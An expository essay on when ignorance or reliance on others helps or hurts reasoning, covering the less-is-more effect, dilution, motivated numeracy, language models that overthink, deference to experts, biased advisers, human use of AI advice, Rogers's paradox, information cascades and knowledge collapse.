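Ignorance can also be useful when it is correlated with the answer to a question. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. Two-thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, compared with all of the Germans, about half of whom had never heard of San Antonio. People hear about large cities more often, so a city they haven't heard of is probably smaller.

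Goldstein and Gigerenzer explain the effect with three sisters who take a test on which of two German cities is larger, with the pairs drawn from the country's 100 largest. The youngest sister has never heard of any of the cities, the middle sister has overheard the names of 50, and the eldest has studied and knows all 100. A sister who recognizes only one of the two cities picks it and is right 80% of the time. If she recognizes both, she is right 60% of the time, and if she recognizes neither, she has to guess.

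The youngest sister scores 50% and the eldest 60%. The middle sister recognizes exactly one city in 50.5% of the pairs, both in 24.75%, and neither in 24.75%, so her expected score is

0.505 × 0.8 + 0.2475 × 0.6 + 0.2475 × 0.5 = 0.676

She does best because only she can use recognition as a clue. When accuracies are fixed, as they are here, and recognition is more accurate than further knowledge, knowing every name is never best.

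The eldest sister loses this clue by studying because she forgets which 50 names she knows only from her textbook. If she remembered, she could treat those names as the middle sister treats unfamiliar ones, and her new knowledge would not hurt her. She would then be right 80% of the time on the mixed pairs and 60% on the rest, for a score of about 70%.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer also ran a simulation without fixed accuracies. A program learned the names of 83 German cities in roughly the order American students would come to recognize them, and applied take-the-best to the information it had. With two facts about each city, it scored lower when it recognized all 83 than when it recognized only 23. With nine facts, a much smaller drop remained.

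The evidence from people is weaker. Lee (2015), in *Evidence for and against a simple interpretation of the less-is-more effect*, gave 225 students questions about cities in four countries. When they recognized only one city, they were ten times as likely to choose it as the other, and those choices were right 74% of the time, compared with 64% when they recognized both cities. But the questions were different, and those with an unfamiliar city were probably easier because the two cities differed more in size.

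If the sisters were typical, students who recognized a moderate number of cities should have outscored those who recognized nearly all of them. But Lee found that accuracy rose slowly as students recognized more cities. The data supported this pattern at least 15 times more strongly than a rise followed by a fall. The simple model also assumes that recognition is equally accurate for every student, but its accuracy varied among them. Katsikopoulos (2010), in *The less-is-more effect*, concludes that in theory the effect should occur often but be small on average. Recognition can be a good clue, but these findings give little reason to avoid learning more names.

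### Irrelevant details and the curse of knowledge

Facts that people know to be true can also mislead them. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident in a claim, then finds a clue that makes it four times as likely as its denial. She should now be 80% confident. Learning a second fact that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false should not change that. But if she averages the two facts, counting the first as 80% and the second as 50%, her confidence will drop to 65%.

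In *The Dilution Effect* (1981), Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley found that subjects made less extreme predictions about a person when irrelevant details accompanied the useful ones. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger found in 1989 that the effect was stronger in people who expected to have to justify their predictions, so greater care seems to have made matters worse. It is partly reasonable to give weight to such details, because in conversation people seldom mention a fact unless they think it matters. But an interviewer who asks about hobbies to be thorough may then give less weight to a candidate's test results.

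Extra information can also make people worse at predicting what less informed people will think. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this the curse of knowledge in a 1989 paper. They asked some subjects to estimate companies' earnings, then told others the actual figures and paid them to predict the first group's estimates. The informed subjects' predictions were too close to the actual figures. Trading in an experimental market reduced the error by about half.

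In a 1990 dissertation, Elizabeth Newton reported a much larger error. She asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs and predict how often listeners would name them. The tappers expected listeners to succeed half the time, but the listeners named only 3 of 120 songs. A tapper hears the tune in her head and can't easily imagine the taps without it. Knowledge would do no harm to someone who could set it aside, but a teacher who can't may do better to test an explanation on a beginner than to rely on her own sense of what is clear.

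### Are numerate people more biased about politics?

Greater skill might also do harm if people use it to defend conclusions they already favour. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017) by giving 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented experiment. Some saw results for a skin cream and others for a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

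The tables were easy to misread. In an example from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, which suggests that gun control reduces crime. Many people instead compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. Kahan and colleagues switched the column headings for some subjects, so that the correct answer sometimes favoured the ban and sometimes counted against it.

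They also measured numeracy, the ability and willingness to reason with numbers. Numerate subjects did better on the skin cream problem, and party made no real difference. On the handgun ban one, subjects with high numeracy were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics than when it suited the other side. For subjects with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points.

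In an experiment by Kahan and colleagues, numeracy helped people read a table that supported their side but made little difference when the table went against them. More skill widened the gap between the parties without making either side less accurate, so the experiment didn't show that numerate people reason worse about politics. Kahan and colleagues add that such reasoning can serve a person's own interests, because her opinion has almost no effect on gun policy but she could lose friends over the wrong one.

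Even the wider gap may not be real. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one independent replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. In emails published in *Dan Kahan tells this story* (2018), Kahan had objected that critics were claiming failed replications based on studies that were too small or designed differently.

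Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested a nationally representative sample of 2,355 Americans, after one of the original authors had confirmed that the survey panel was suitable. They used the original numbers and five political topics, including gun control. People were 9 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the gap was larger among the less numerate, but the difference was not statistically significant. This study was larger and more representative than the original, so it should carry more weight. It suggests that political bias is real but that skill with numbers does not increase it.

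### Language models that reason for too long

Developers now train many language models (AI systems that produce text) to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which usually makes the models more accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. They tested nine models from 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. In one set of trials, they told the models how much to reason. In another, they had each model answer every question five times and compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones.

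The simplest task was to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a text that also contained irrelevant probability statements or computer code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the text contained probability statements, and to about 80% when it contained code. When a question contained five irrelevant statements, R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest. o3's accuracy was steadier, and it improved on the questions with code when the researchers told the model to reason more.

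Some models also used a complicated method because a question looked like a famous puzzle. One question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked only how many rooms there were. Adding irrelevant statements to such questions often raised accuracy, especially for o3, apparently because the statements made the puzzle harder to recognize.

In a more realistic task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their habits. Hours of study correlated most strongly with grades (0.73). As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Adding eight or sixteen examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this, because the extra information showed the model which facts mattered.

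When Gema and colleagues set how much models reasoned about logic puzzles, more reasoning had mixed effects on accuracy. When the amount was not set, longer attempts were less accurate, but the extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, since a model that goes wrong early may continue for longer trying to resolve a contradiction. The trials with a set amount are therefore better evidence of whether longer reasoning causes errors. The researchers also found no decline in accuracy on several standard arithmetic tests.

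Further reasoning can help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. Suppose each extra round of checking corrects 5% of a model's wrong answers but spoils 2% of its right ones. If the model starts with 50% right, a round adds 2.5 points and takes away 1, so accuracy rises. If it starts with 95% right, a round adds 0.25 points and takes away 1.9, so accuracy falls. With repeated checking, accuracy approaches about 71% from any starting point. An ideal reasoner would change an answer only when that made it more likely to be right, so checking would never lower its accuracy on average.

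More recent work suggests the problem has continued. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports tests of six models on four groups of benchmarks. Researchers asked for an answer at successive points in the reasoning, and the models were 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points less accurate at the end than at their best point. Most of the later steps changed nothing, but harmful changes made up a growing share of the rest. These gaps probably exaggerate what a model could gain by stopping early. The researchers identified the best point afterwards, when chance can make one point look better than it is, and a model has to decide when to stop without knowing the correct answer.

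On easy questions, extra reasoning wastes effort more often than it causes errors. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, for very little gain. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a finding that the best length of reasoning gets shorter as models become more capable. If so, a stronger model that reasons for as long as a weaker one will overthink more.

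It is less clear how far this applies to the newest commercial models. Developers have replaced most of the models that Gema and colleagues tested, and outsiders usually can't interrupt a leading commercial model's reasoning to see what it would have answered. Training can also change how longer reasoning affects accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model for questions about sound whose accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After its developers rewarded good reasoning and penalized needless length, its accuracy rose to 77.1% with only about 35 to 40 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning.

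A long prompt can make a language model perform worse even when the extra text contains nothing distracting. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Yufeng Du and colleagues tested five models on mathematics, coding and questions about a text. They lengthened the input with irrelevant material but checked that the models could still find everything they needed. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85%, and it fell even when the added material was only blank space. Performance improved when a model repeated the relevant passages before starting on the problem, which in effect turned a long question into a short one.

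## When can an agent rely on an expert instead of knowing for itself?

An agent who lacks the resources to learn something, or who would use the knowledge poorly, can ask someone who already knows. Bostrom claims that an agent with reliable expert advice may even be indifferent to having knowledge of its own. We can test this claim by adding an adviser to the horse race.

### How reliable the adviser must be

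Suppose the bettor can ask an adviser who names the winner 90% of the time, whichever horse wins. At the usual stakes, she wins $1 if she bets correctly and loses $2 if she doesn't. Without his advice she doesn't bet, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 to her.

The earlier weather report favours the winning horse 75% of the time and is worth $0.25 on its own, but it adds nothing to the adviser's pick if their errors are independent. Suppose he names horse A and the report favours horse B. His advice makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of A, and the report divides them by 3, which leaves 3 to 1, or 75%. That is above the 2/3 she needs, so she still backs A. If the report also favours A, she is more confident but makes the same bet.

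The same report is worth buying if the adviser is right only 80% of the time.

| | Adviser right 90% | Adviser right 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the advice alone | $0.70 | $0.40 |
| Chance that the report agrees with him | 70% | 65% |
| Credence in his horse if it agrees | 96% | 92% |
| Credence in his horse if it disagrees | 75% | 57% |
| Best act if it disagrees | Back his horse | Stay out |
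| Value of the advice and the report together | $0.70 | $0.50 |
| What the report adds | $0 | $0.10 |

With the weaker adviser, she bets only when the report agrees with him. The horse he picks then wins 12 times in 13, so the bet has an expected utility of 12/13 − 2/13 = 0.77. The report agrees with him with probability 0.65, so her overall expected utility is 0.65 × 0.77 = 0.50.

The report stops being useful once the adviser is right more than 6 times in 7, or about 86% of the time. Above that point, Bostrom's claim is correct for this bettor, but only for this report and these stakes. If a losing bet cost $4, she would need a credence of 80% to bet, so she would not bet when the report contradicted even the 90% adviser, and the report would be worth 7.5 cents. At the original stakes, a perfect report would still add 30 cents to the value of the 90% adviser's advice. If he were away for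 one race in ten, the ordinary report would be worth 2.5 cents a race as a backup. Higher stakes may likewise give someone who leaves minor complaints to her doctor good reason to learn more before agreeing to a dangerous operation.

### What it means to defer

The bettor defers to her adviser when she adopts his judgment as her own. Philosophers usually define this with a principle called Reflection, which extends to experts the trust that Skyrms required an agent to have in her own later credences:

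Credence in a claim, given that the expert's credence in it is x, equals x

If she learns that a forecaster's credence in rain is 0.7, hers should become 0.7.

This definition fails for experts who are unsure whether they are the ones to trust. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such experts modest in *Deference Done Better*. Their numbers can be applied to a patient who wants to defer to the better of two doctors, and who thinks Dr Ames and Dr Bell are equally likely to be the better one. Ames is 90% confident that she is the better doctor, and Bell is 80% confident that he is. Suppose the patient learns that the better doctor is 90% confident that Ames is better. Only Ames has that level of confidence, so the patient should now be certain that Ames is better, but Reflection would require the patient to be only 90% confident.

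Some philosophers have proposed that the patient should instead adopt the credence the expert would have after learning that she is the expert. Ames would then become certain too, so she and the patient would agree. But this rule is too easy to meet. Suppose each doctor is 80% confident that the other is better. Either would become certain of the truth after learning it, so the patient still counts as deferring to the better doctor. Yet the better doctor actually thinks the other is probably better. If the patient bet $1 at even odds on who was better, she would lose every time by letting the better doctor choose for her, but break even on average by choosing for herself.

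Dorst and colleagues therefore say that an agent defers to an expert if, whatever decision she faces, she expects to do at least as well using the expert's credences as using her own current ones. The patient meets this condition in the first case, where the better doctor always picks the winning side of the bet, but not in the second.

They prove that this holds exactly when learning that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least t would make the agent's own estimate at least t. It also holds exactly when the agent expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own on every measure in a very wide class. This second equivalence fails if accuracy is judged by only a single popular measure.

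Trusting an expert on yes-or-no questions is not enough for an agent to rely on the expert for every decision. Dorst had earlier conjectured that a principle about such questions would be enough, but a computer search found a counterexample with three possible outcomes. The agent's credences in the outcomes are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a bet pays 29, −3 and −13 respectively. Its expected value is −0.26 by her credences, so she should decline it. The expert might have any of three sets of credences and would accept the bet with all of them, so the agent would rather decide about it herself, even though she meets the principle for yes-or-no questions.

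Most deference covers only certain questions. Few people would let a weather forecaster choose their career, for example. The essay *Local Trust* describes a forecaster, Alice, who is always 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% confident of rain. A listener who learns that Alice is at least 75% confident becomes 75% confident too. But if the listener learns that Alice is exactly 75% confident, the listener becomes only 70% confident, because Alice seems slightly overconfident at that level. The listener therefore violates Reflection, which requires matching the expert's confidence once it is known. This can happen even when Alice has no doubts about her own expertise. The listener would still rather let Alice decide about any bet on rain than decide without hearing the forecast.

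The client can do better still by hearing Alice's forecast and then deciding for herself. If a bet on rain breaks even at a 72% chance of rain, for example, Alice would accept it at a forecast of 75% or 100%, while her client would accept it only at 100%. The client knows less than Alice about the weather, but what she knows about Alice helps her decide when to bet.

### Knowing whom to trust

A reliable adviser is of little use to someone who can't tell him from an unreliable one. Suppose the bettor has time to consult one of two tipsters. One is right 90% of the time and the other guesses, but she doesn't know which is which. If she picks one at random, he will be right 70% of the time, and his advice will be worth $0.10. Knowing which one to ask would raise that to $0.70, even if she knew nothing about horses, so she should pay up to $0.60 to find out.

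In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could investigate any one of them, but he doesn't have time to investigate them all. He also lacks the talent for some. He struggled with calculus and failed, so he doubts that he could ever understand the evidence for relativity. He thinks such beliefs are rational if the believer has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for them. He argues that people who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. Matheson, in *Why Think for Yourself*, accepts that thinking for oneself is almost never the best available way to reach an answer, and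 so has to explain why someone who wants the truth should value it.

Hardwig also claims that an expert's word is not evidence for what the expert says, because the case for a claim gets no stronger when a layperson learns that someone has proved it. Learning this adds nothing to the total evidence in the world, but it does give the layperson more evidence than before. The adviser's word raises the bettor's credence from 50% to 90%, and she should bet accordingly.

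The harder problem is how the agent can tell who is an expert. Hardwig admits that a layperson can catch only the more obvious quacks. A patient can ask his doctor and other physicians about the local cardiologists, but then he is relying on more experts. Hardwig replies that even a layperson who ends up with a lesser expert will do better than by trusting his own opinion. This holds for the two tipsters, since a random choice between them is worth $0.10 and the bettor's own opinion is worth nothing. But it depends on how bad the worse tipster is. If he were right only 40% of the time, a random choice would be right 65% of the time, and the bettor would do better not to bet.

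Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks a layperson can do more to tell experts apart. He defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people, and can use it to answer new questions. He imagines a driver resting with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing cars. The driver may reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. He can then tell that the speaker is unreliable without having his own opinion about the cars.

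When two experts disagree, Goldman suggests that a novice can use five kinds of evidence:

1. **The experts' arguments.** A novice may not be able to follow them, but she can notice that one expert answers objections and the other avoids them. A practised debater can mislead her here.
2. **The opinions of other experts.** She can find out how many agree with each side.
3. **Appraisals of the experts.** Degrees, licences and professional honours record what other specialists thought of them.
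4. **Interests and biases.** An expert may earn money or standing from one of the answers.
5. **Track records.** Goldman thinks these may be the best evidence a novice can get. She can't check an astronomer's calculations, but she can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

Goldman warns against simply counting how many experts agree. If one expert is right 80% of the time, agreement from a second, independent and equally reliable expert raises the novice's credence from 80% to 94%. Agreement from a disciple who repeats whatever the first expert says leaves it at 80%. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that the principle behind this warning doesn't hold in general. For example, if the disciple chose his teacher after watching several at work, his choice is some evidence that the teacher is good.

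A more recent paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, grants that novices shouldn't try to settle the disputed issue themselves, since experts have a large advantage from their training. But it argues that judging the experts won't reliably lead novices to a better justified belief either. Judging experts takes skill too. A novice may not know which journals are respectable, which honours are hard to win, or whether a forecaster's successes were on easy questions.

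The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave a more optimistic answer in 2011. She argued that ordinary people with internet access can find out whether someone has the relevant training, has a record of dishonesty, and agrees with most other specialists. Her main case was climate science, where these checks all favour the same side. Many people still reject the consensus, which is evidence that they don't make the checks or don't trust the results. That is different from being unable to make them.

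A novice can also gain from experts without being able to rank them. Suppose the bettor has time to hear both tipsters and bets only when they name the same horse. The guesser agrees with the good tipster half the time, and the horse they both name wins 90% of the time. This policy is worth 0.5 × 0.70 = $0.35, even though she still doesn't know which tipster is the expert. The objection is therefore strongest when experts disagree and the novice can't delay the decision. If she can wait, she may do best not to decide until they agree.

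### Advisers with aims of their own

A tipster who only wants the bettor to win has no reason to mislead her, but a builder may want his customer to spend more than she should. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed advice like the builder's in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an adviser knows a fact that the listener doesn't and can say anything without penalty. He wants her to choose a somewhat different action from the one that is best for her, and she knows what he wants.

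Suppose the right amount for a homeowner to spend on her roof is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000. The builder knows the right amount but wants her to spend $1,000 more. Each of them dislikes a departure from their preferred amount in proportion to the square of the difference. If she believed whatever exact figure he gave, he would overstate the right amount by $1,000. She would expect this and subtract $1,000, so he would add more, and she would soon learn nothing from his exact figures.

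She can still rely on vague advice. Suppose he says only "small job" or "big job", and she takes "small" to mean that the right amount is below $3,000. Knowing only the range, she spends the middle of it, which is $1,500 for a small job and $6,500 for a big one. When the right amount is exactly $3,000, he would like her to spend $4,000, which is $2,500 away from both figures, so he doesn't care which he says. He prefers to say "small" when the right amount is lower than $3,000 and "big" when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie. The boundary can't be at $5,000, because he would then call a $4,900 job big.

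With a bias of $1,000, he can't credibly distinguish more than two sizes. The smaller his bias, the more precise his advice can be.

The economist Wouter Dessein asked in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) whether the listener should instead let the adviser decide. If the homeowner lets the builder decide, he will overspend by exactly his bias but use everything he knows. The table compares her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) under each arrangement. If she ignored him and always spent $5,000, her typical error would be $2,887.

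| Builder's bias | What he can credibly tell her | Error if she consults him | Error if he decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | Small, medium or big | $1,262 | $500 |
| $1,000 | Small or big | $1,756 | $1,000 |
| $2,000 | Under or over $1,000 | $2,466 | $2,000 |
| $3,000 | Nothing | $2,887 | $3,000 |

Dessein found that delegating to an adviser is better than consulting him whenever his bias is small enough. In this example, delegation is better whenever the builder can credibly tell her anything at all, because she loses more from his vague advice than from his overspending. She can do better still by capping what he spends. If his bias is $3,000 and the cap is $7,000, her typical error falls to $2,324, so even a strongly biased builder becomes worth employing.

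Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang reported in 2006 that in laboratory versions of the game, advisers revealed more of what they knew, and listeners trusted them more, than the theory predicts for people who care only about money. Real advisers may also care about their reputations. But the homeowner in the model knows the size of the builder's bias, and many customers don't. A customer who believes the bias is $500 when it is really $3,000 will let the builder decide when she should not.

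Reputation is a poor guide when customers can't judge a service even after receiving it. If a mechanic replaces a gearbox and the car runs well, the driver still doesn't know whether a cheaper repair would have worked. Michael Darby and Edi Karni described such services in 1973, and economists call them credence goods because buyers have to take their quality on trust. Other customers' satisfaction is therefore little evidence of the mechanic's honesty. This means that the kind of evidence Goldman considers best is missing for car repair, the example most people would give of sensible ignorance.

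In a field experiment published in 2020, Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 28% of the dentists recommended treatment. Some of these recommendations may have been honest mistakes, but they would have cost the patient just as much.

A customer can sometimes pay one expert for a diagnosis and another for the repair, so that the first has nothing to gain from finding faults. Making sellers liable for inadequate treatment can also help. In a large laboratory experiment published in 2011, Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter found that liability greatly improved results, while letting customers verify which treatment they had received made little difference. The law may therefore protect a patient who knows no dentistry better than watching her dentist more closely would.

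### How well people use advice from AI

People who take advice from an AI system can make two opposite mistakes. Over-reliance is following the advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overruling it when it is right. If a system is right 80% of the time, someone who always follows it will be too. Someone who corrects a fifth of its errors but overrules a tenth of its right answers will be right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of the time, so she would do better to always follow it.

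Results like this are common. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. Explaining the AI's advice did not significantly improve people's decisions. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two did alone.

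Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave studied over-reliance in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, along with an optional chat assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, people consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, compared with having no assistant, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

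These people clearly failed to check the advice, but the figures don't show that using the assistant was a mistake. If its effects stayed the same, the assistant would raise accuracy overall as long as it was right more than 15/40, or 37.5%, of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, it would raise accuracy by 21 points. Experiments that plant many errors can measure whether people notice them, but they exaggerate the harm from over-reliance on a reliable system.

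Training may not stop people from following bad advice from an AI. In a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group saw only correct recommendations, while the other saw deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%. The gap would have been larger if the second group had followed all the bad advice, but their own knowledge did not fully protect them. With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain.

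Other experiments have found the opposite mistake. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky asked people online to judge whether statements were true, with the help of an AI system's predictions. People moved their judgments too little towards the predictions, mainly because they overrated their own information and less because they distrusted the AI. They also put in less effort when the system was confident. The best arrangement was to let the system decide the cases it was confident about and leave the rest to people, who could still see its predictions. As with Dessein's adviser, most of the benefit came from delegating. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the gain from automating the confident cases.

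An accurate adviser can be of little use to a client who doesn't know what to tell it, so testing the adviser alone may not show how much it will help. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems, and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek (*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, 2025). Working alone from the full descriptions, three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than a control group who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users often left out important symptoms, and often failed to pick out the right suggestion when a model made it. Newer models may ask better questions than these did.

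Developers often hope that explanations will help people decide when to follow a system. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has all the facts of a case and the system's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because the explanation is, in Blackwell's terms, a garbling of what she already has. Explanations can therefore help only people who don't make full use of the facts they have, which is nearly everyone. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In a 2025 experiment with 308 participants, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations from a language model made people rely on it more, whether its answer was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answer came with sources or the explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check an answer against a source, but an explanation comes from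 the same model that may have made the mistake.

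## What happens to knowledge when most agents rely on others?

A bettor who follows a good tipster doesn't need to study horses, but the tipster does. If everyone relied on tips, nobody would study horses and there would be no good tips to follow. Learning often benefits people who did none of the work. Suppose it would take 10 units of effort to find out which of a village's two wells is cleaner, and the answer is worth 4 to each of five households. Together they would gain 20, but no household gains enough to justify doing the work alone, so each waits for another to do it. Downs's voters leave political reading to others for the same reason.

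People tend to learn less than would be best for the group when much of the benefit of learning goes to others. Economists call such a benefit a positive externality. How much people still learn depends on whether learning becomes more or less rewarding as fewer people do it.

### Rogers's paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers compared people who learn for themselves with people who copy. In an illustration of his model with invented numbers, knowing which plants are safe to eat is worth 10. A learner always finds out, but the effort of learning subtracts 4, leaving 6. A copier avoids that effort by imitating a random member of the previous generation. In each generation, there is a 10% chance that the environment has changed and made all the old behaviour useless.

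If p is the share of copiers and q is a copier's chance of being right, then

q = 0.9 × [(1 − p) + p × q]

The person she imitates is either a learner, who was right, or another copier, who was right with probability q.

| Share of copiers | Chance that a copier is right | Copier gets | Learner gets | Group average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost none | 90% | 9.00 | 6 | 6.00 |
| 55% | 80% | 8.02 | 6 | 7.11 |
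| 83% | 60% | 6.00 | 6 | 6.00 |
| 95% | 31% | 3.10 | 6 | 3.25 |

In Rogers's model, whichever strategy does better becomes more common. Copying therefore spreads until five people in six are copiers, when everyone gets 6, the same as if nobody copied. The group does best with about 55% copiers, but at that point a learner still gains by switching to copying. Later writers called the finding that copying leaves people no better off Rogers's paradox, because most anthropologists think that learning from others helped humans to thrive.

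The paradox depends on people copying blindly. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1995 that copying can raise the group's average if it makes learning easier or more accurate, for example by letting people learn only when they need to. Magnus Enquist, Kimmo Eriksson and Stefano Ghirlanda analysed one such strategy in *Critical Social Learning* (2007). A critical learner copies first, and learns for herself only if the copied behaviour fails. If everyone does this, each generation ends up with the right behaviour, so copying the previous generation works 90% of the time and each person gets 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, while a blind copier in the same group gets 9.

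If checking costs more than 0.6, however, blind copying becomes the better choice, and some people will stop checking. At a cost of 1, the two strategies do equally well when 44% of people copy blindly, and everyone gets 8.33, still well above 6. Checking helps only if people can tell when a copied behaviour has failed. This is easy with a plant that makes them ill, but hard with a gearbox repair that may have been unnecessary.

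### Information cascades

Relying on others can also lead people to disregard evidence they already have. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch modeled this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), and Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year.

Suppose diners arrive one at a time and choose between two restaurants, A and B, that seem equally likely to be better. Each diner has privately heard a recommendation that is right 70% of the time. She can see where earlier diners went, but not what they had heard. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own recommendation. The table shows what happens if the first two diners both choose A.

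| Diner | Earlier choices | Credence in A if she heard A | Credence in A if she heard B | Her choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | None | 70% | 30% | What she heard |
| Second | A | 84% | 50% | What she heard |
| Third | A, A | 93% | 70% | A in either case |
| Fourth | A, A, A | 93% | 70% | A in either case |

The third diner chooses A no matter what she has heard, so her choice gives the fourth no new evidence. The fourth diner and everyone after her are therefore in the same position as the third, which is called an information cascade.

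The first two recommendations are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. If they differ, they cancel out, and the next two diners start afresh. The cascade therefore leads to the worse restaurant with probability 0.09/0.58, or about 16%, however many diners there are. If a hundred diners had pooled their recommendations and followed the majority, they would have chosen the worse restaurant less than once in 10,000 times.

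Each diner chooses sensibly. A third diner who heard that B is better is right 70% of the time if she follows the others and 30% of the time if she doesn't. But when she follows them, the diners behind her can't tell what she heard.

Since a cascade may depend on what only two people heard, a little public information can break it. If the tenth diner announces that she heard B, the next diner who also heard B knows of two recommendations for each option and will follow her own.

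In a 1997 laboratory experiment by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, cascades formed in more than two-thirds of the rounds where they were possible. But people follow others less readily than they should in theory. Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) and found that the average participant went against her own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. This stubbornness cost the participants money, but it gave later participants more information.

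### Why prices can't reveal everything

Investors can learn from other people's research by looking at prices. If a share's price already reflects everything that anyone knows about the company, an investor doesn't need to study it herself. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if all prices did this, nobody would pay for research, and there would then be no research for prices to reflect.

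In their model, the price also moves for reasons unrelated to the company, so anyone who only watches the price learns part of what the researchers know. If some traders pay for research and others don't, the two groups must do equally well, which requires that

Cost of research = (1 / 2a) × ln(uncertainty of those who see only the price ÷ uncertainty of those who paid)

Here a measures how strongly traders dislike risk, ln is the natural logarithm, and uncertainty is the variance of the share's value given what a trader knows. If the price revealed everything, the two uncertainties would be equal and the right-hand side would be zero, which can't happen if research costs anything. If a is 0.01 and research costs $20, the traders who rely on the price must have about 1.5 times as much uncertainty as those who do the research.

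Prices can therefore be informative, but not completely. Some traders in this market still do research, because it becomes more profitable when fewer traders do it. In Rogers's model too, learning gains an advantage over copying as learners become rarer.

### Knowledge collapse under AI advice

Learning may instead become less rewarding as it becomes rarer. This happens in a model from the working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed.

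A doctor needs general knowledge of how diseases work and specific knowledge about her patient. In the model, specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. When she works hard on a case, she learns more about the patient and adds slightly to what the whole profession knows. Her contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect her, so she considers only her own patient when deciding how hard to work.

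An AI system that gives accurate advice about individual patients replaces some of this work. A doctor who uses it makes better decisions with less effort, as we would expect from Good's theorem. But the profession gains less general knowledge from her cases, and existing knowledge goes out of date as diseases and treatments change:

Uncertainty next period = 1 ÷ (general knowledge now + what this period's effort adds) + change in the world

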